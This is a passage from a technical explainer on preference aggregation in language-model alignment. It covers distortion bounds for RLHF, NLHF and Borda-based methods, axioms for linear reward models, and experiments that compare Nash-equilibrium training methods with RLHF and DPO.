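In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured how much harm this missing information can do. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers a to b with probability σ(β(u(a) − u(b))). A higher β makes choices more predictable. Users may have completely different utilities, so the Bradley–Terry model holds for each user but not necessarily for the population.

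The distortion of a method is the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations and with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that the method always achieves at least half of the best possible average. Their results depend on the quantity

D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

If users choose a response of utility 1 over one of utility 0 in 99% of comparisons, β is about 4.6 and D is 2.34.

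| Method | Distortion | At β = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Any method, with one comparison per user and many responses** | At least D | At least 2.34 |
| **Von Neumann winner, and NLHF with or without a KL limit** | D | 2.34 |
| **Borda winner, and RLHF without a KL limit** | More than D, at most D² | Between 2.34 and 5.50 |
| **RLHF with a KL limit** | Can grow exponentially with β | No upper bound proven |

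Every method can lose utility when a small minority has much stronger preferences than the majority. Suppose 18.7% of users value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81.3% value response a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. With β = 4.6, the minority's preference is ten times as strong, but it moves their win probabilities only about 4.3 times as far from 1/2 because the logistic curve flattens. The two groups' preferences cancel out, so every duel is even. Response a has an average utility of 0.187 and the others only 0.081, but single comparisons do not reveal this difference. If the majority were slightly larger, response a would lose to every other response.

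When choices are noisier, comparisons give more information about how strongly users prefer one response to another. At β = 1, a user picks a response of utility 1 over one of utility 0 only 73% of the time, and D is 1.08. The curve is then almost straight over the relevant range, so win rates nearly follow average utility.

The proof for NLHF uses the fact that the equilibrium policy does not lose to any permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. For any two policies, Gölz and colleagues show that

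p(π,ρ) − 1/2 ≤ β · (U(π)/4 − ℓ · U(ρ)), where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β

and U is average utility. Let π be the equilibrium policy and ρ the one with the highest average utility. The left side is then at least zero, so U(ρ)/U(π) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D. The Borda rule compares both the winner and the best response with random opponents instead of with each other. The proof therefore has to use such an inequality twice, which leads to D².

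The von Neumann winner has the better guarantee, so caring about average utility does not automatically favor Borda. But distortion describes the worst-case population. In the color example with evenly spaced utilities, the Borda winner has the higher average.

The exponential result for RLHF arises when annotators rarely compare the responses that the policy can produce. Suppose 96% of users value responses a, b and c at 0.22, 0 and 1, while the other 4% value only b, at 1. Nearly all comparisons involve c, which beats both a and b, but b wins slightly more often against c than a does (4.9% compared with 4.6%). The reward model therefore ranks b above a. If the reference policy almost never produces c, the KL limit forces RLHF to choose mainly between a and b, and it favors b. Yet a has about five times b's average utility and would win 70% of direct duels against b, which NLHF takes into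 account.

Developers often draw the compared responses from the reference policy itself, which rules out this mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open the question of RLHF's distortion in that case. They also compare NLHF only with policies equally close to the reference policy, so a strong penalty can leave average utility low despite the guarantee.

The average can also be high while one group fares badly. Gölz and colleagues name fairness as another open problem, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) applies the idea of distortion to groups.

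### When a reward model overrides everyone

These results for RLHF let the reward model assign any number to any response. In practice, a reward model has to generalize from features of the responses. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. They assume that each voter also ranks responses by such a sum, with personal weights, and they test two axioms:

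- Pareto optimality: if every voter prefers a to b, a must get the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority preferences form a ranking that some choice of weights can produce, the rewards must produce that ranking.

Ge and colleagues prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model can violate both, even if voters compare every pair equally often. The same is true of a broad class of convex loss functions. If rewards don't have to be weighted sums, the fitted rewards rank the options as the Borda rule does, which always respects unanimous preferences.

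The failure comes from the weighted sum and the fitting procedure together. Each weight affects many comparisons, so the weights with the lowest total loss can reverse a unanimous preference if this improves the fit on other comparisons. The weighted sum alone does not cause the failure, since any single voter's weights would respect every unanimous preference.

Ge and colleagues prove that when rewards must be weighted sums, every rule that uses only the majority's preference on each pair violates Pareto optimality for some electorates. Their rule, based on Copeland scores, adds unanimous preferences as a constraint and satisfies both axioms. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), which relaxes the linear model, reports that Hollender and Kraiczy have since found the same violations.

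The theorem treats the features as fixed. Developers usually train the whole network, which can learn new features that separate the responses better, so a large reward model may violate these axioms less often than the theorem suggests.

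## Whether models trained toward the equilibrium do better

A von Neumann winner's guarantee covers even its strongest opponent, but most experiments measure only how often a trained model beats one or two others. A model may clearly win such a test for reasons that have little to do with the equilibrium, such as training on fresher responses than its rival or learning from a more accurate judge. The most informative experiments keep these factors the same.

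### Self-play on small problems and control tasks

Swamy and colleagues first tested SPO in 2024 on problems for which they wrote the preferences themselves. In the simplest problem, three groups each had a consistent ranking of three options, but their combined preferences formed a cycle. SPO came very close to the exact von Neumann winner for a range of group sizes. Training on a reward model typically produced a policy that almost always chose the same option.

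They also trained a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface. Its final position lost to any position in the 45-degree sector ahead of it, so no direction was best. Within a sector, positions farther from the center won. During training, the robot's final positions traced full circles around the center. This fits SPO's guarantee, which covers only the average of all policies.

Other control tasks suited the reward model better. When the run with the higher true reward always won, SPO learned at least as fast as the reward-model method. When some judgments were wrong at random, SPO matched that method on some tasks but did noticeably worse on others. A fitted reward model averages such errors over many comparisons, whereas SPO used each judgment directly.

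In the last group of tasks, the robot had to collect as much reward as possible early on but stay below a limit in the final quarter of each run. SPO learned this consistently, while the reward-model method often struggled. However, that reward model scored each moment without information about earlier ones, so it could not represent the rule. A reward model for language scores the complete response, so it does not have this limitation.

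Access to new data cannot explain these differences, because both methods could receive new judgments throughout. When Swamy and colleagues froze the reward model partway through training, its results consistently got worse.

### Summaries judged by PaLM 2

Munos and colleagues tested NLHF on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. They trained a preference model and a reward model of the same size on the same 92,820 comparisons. The preference model matched human choices on about 78% of test pairs and the reward model on about 76%. They then used each one to train a smaller summarization model for 10,000 steps. The RLHF baseline also generated new summaries throughout training.

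PaLM 2 Large, a much larger Google model, compared the finished models on 2,000 samples per pair, with a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points. The table shows how often it preferred each Nash-MD model to the RLHF baseline. The weight is the starting model's share of the mixture used as the opponent during training.

| Weight on the starting model | Preferred to RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (pure self-play) | 48.9% |
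| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (best response to the starting model) | 14.8% |

The 59.8% is weaker evidence for the equilibrium than it may seem, because a model trained with a fixed weight above zero learns to do well against a mixture instead of against itself. Of the settings in the table, only pure self-play would stay at the regularized equilibrium after reaching it, and pure self-play roughly tied with RLHF.

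The best response to the starting model did worst, and Munos and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to the preference model. But on their training measure, the preference model's output adjusted for the KL penalty, the best response scored 93.3% against the starting model, while the Nash-MD model with weight 0.125 scored 98.6%. If the best response had overfitted, it should have scored higher than the Nash-MD model. It may instead have run out of useful feedback, since duels against an opponent that nearly always loses give little indication of how to improve.

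Self-play also scored much higher against RLHF on the training measure (74.1%) than under PaLM 2 (48.9%). Some of this gap may come from the KL penalty and some from adaptation to one particular preference model.

Munos and colleagues warn that they did not design the experiment to rank the methods. NLHF and RLHF learned from different models, so the quality of those models affects the result. They also used the same settings for all NLHF methods. They suggest this could explain why some of their results differ from those of Calandriello and colleagues, who tuned each method separately in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024).

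The best of several settings can also look good partly by luck. The six mixtures averaged a 48.3% win rate against RLHF, and only the weights 0.125 and 0.375 beat RLHF by more than the margin of error. But Calandriello and colleagues also found that 0.125 was the best weight for Nash-MD. The October 2026 tutorial by Zeng and colleagues still cites 59.8% as NLHF's result, and lists the difficulty of solving a max–min problem as a drawback of the method.

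### The summarization results as a preference matrix

Munos and colleagues compared every pair among fourteen models, so their results form a preference matrix like that of a dueling bandit. The Nash-MD model with weight 0.125 beats all thirteen others, which makes it the Condorcet winner. Its narrowest win, 53.0% against the model with weight 0.375, is just outside the margin of error.

The same model is therefore the Copeland winner and the von Neumann winner. It is also the Borda winner, with an average win rate of 66.4%. A developer choosing among these fourteen models would pick it under every definition and would not need a lottery.

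Three models farther down may form a cycle. RLHF beats self-play in 51.1% of comparisons, and self-play beats one of the Nash-EMA models in 51.2%. That model, whose weights are an average over earlier versions, beats RLHF in 51.0%. All three leads are within the margin of error, so the cycle may be noise.

Beating thirteen models does not show that a model is close to the equilibrium, because some other model might still beat it. A stricter test would be to train a new model specifically to beat the winner, which Munos and colleagues did not do.

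### Comparisons with other online methods

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares three methods that all collect new comparisons during training. Two of them, online IPO and the paper's own Nash Prox, train toward the equilibrium. The third, online DPO, assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Each started from Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and the larger Gemma3-27B-IT judged the resulting models on prompts held out from training.

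Nash Prox beat online DPO in 53.4% of comparisons, but online IPO, which also aims for the equilibrium, lost to online DPO in 52.8%. Both results are statistically significant, with a 99.9% confidence interval of plus or minus 1.7 points. Aiming for the equilibrium was therefore not enough to produce a gain over online DPO. Nash Prox beat online IPO in 56.3% of comparisons, and the main difference between them is that Nash Prox adds a penalty for moving away from a target model. That penalty may also explain its lead over online DPO.

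Another result counts against online IPO. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) introduces DAR, an RLHF method that had higher win rates than online IPO and online DPO. GPT-4-Turbo judged responses to 1,000 test prompts, and each method had three training runs.

Online DPO is an imperfect baseline for this question. Swamy and colleagues point out that DPO, applied repeatedly to fresh comparisons, may also find the von Neumann winner on average. If so, a method that narrowly beats online DPO could be approaching the same target faster.

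The benefit of fresh data can be much larger than these leads. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, with online and offline DPO and measured how often each beat the original model. Online DPO won more often on all five automatic quality measures, by 2.9 to 19.3 percentage points. The paper's own equilibrium method scored higher still. But these measures score each image separately, so the preferences they produce cannot contain cycles, and the additional gain probably comes from something other than handling cycles.

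### How much of the gain comes from the teacher

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) is harder to interpret because it combines several changes. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reports independent tests of DNO on two openly available models, using runs from 2024. In each of three rounds, the model wrote five answers per prompt. GPT-4o rated these answers and one of its own from 0 to 6, and the model then trained with the DPO loss on pairs whose ratings clearly differed.

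GPT-4o also served as judge and opponent on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. The win rates below are statistically corrected for answer length.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.7% | 6.8% |
| Offline DPO | 37.0% | 7.1% |
| DNO, three rounds | 45.3% | 18.4% |

The DPO baseline learned from a fixed dataset of older answers, so DNO had both fresher data and a stronger teacher. To measure the teacher's contribution, Tsai and colleagues removed GPT-4o's own answers but kept its ratings. Under the same settings, the Llama model's win rate fell from 43.9% with the full method to 37.0%, almost exactly the score of offline DPO. Tsai and colleagues caution that the two runs used different data and amounts of training, so the similar scores don't establish that the methods perform equally well. But they suggest that imitating a stronger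 model may account for much of the gain.

Handling cyclic preferences cannot explain the result, because GPT-4o gave each answer a single rating, and preferences based on such ratings cannot form a cycle. The practical version of DNO therefore loses the main advantage of a general preference model. DNO's theoretical guarantee also applies to the mixture of models from all rounds, but Tsai and colleagues tested only individual models.

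The judge may have inflated the scores as well. Tsai and colleagues cite research showing that judges favor models trained on the judge's own output. Answers also grew much longer, from an average of 1,375 characters to 7,506 for Mistral, and nobody has checked whether the length correction works for answers that long.

An online DPO run could have separated the effect of fresh data from that of other factors. The paper's run received little tuning and finished below the starting model, and the paper draws no conclusion from it.

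Scores from other papers do not establish whether equilibrium methods do better. Tsai and colleagues cite length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 42.6% for INPO, an equilibrium method that needs no proprietary model, and 44.7% for SimPO, which assumes a reward and uses a fixed dataset. Both methods used versions of Llama 3 8B, but SimPO started from one that had already gone through more training.

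### Changing only the choice of winner

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, came closer to isolating the effect of the target by leaving the language model unchanged. For each prompt, the model generates several answers, and a preference model estimates the win probability for every pair. A linear program then finds the von Neumann winner, a probability distribution over those answers, and the system samples its reply from it.

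Hosseini and colleagues compared the lottery with picking the Borda winner, using the same sampling setup and preference model. In three comparisons judged by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the lottery had win rates of 73.5%, 68.8% and 48.8%, and the Borda winner had 72.5%, 67.9% and 45.7%.

Neither fresher data nor a better preference model can explain these leads of 0.9 to 3.1 points. They are about as small as one would expect if most sets of answers have a Condorcet winner that is also the Borda winner. Training could produce larger differences, because it can move a model toward answers that the original model would almost never generate.

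In all of these language-model comparisons, another model judged the finished systems, so the results are only indirect evidence of what people prefer. The experiments used research models and do not show whether any developer trains a released product toward the equilibrium.
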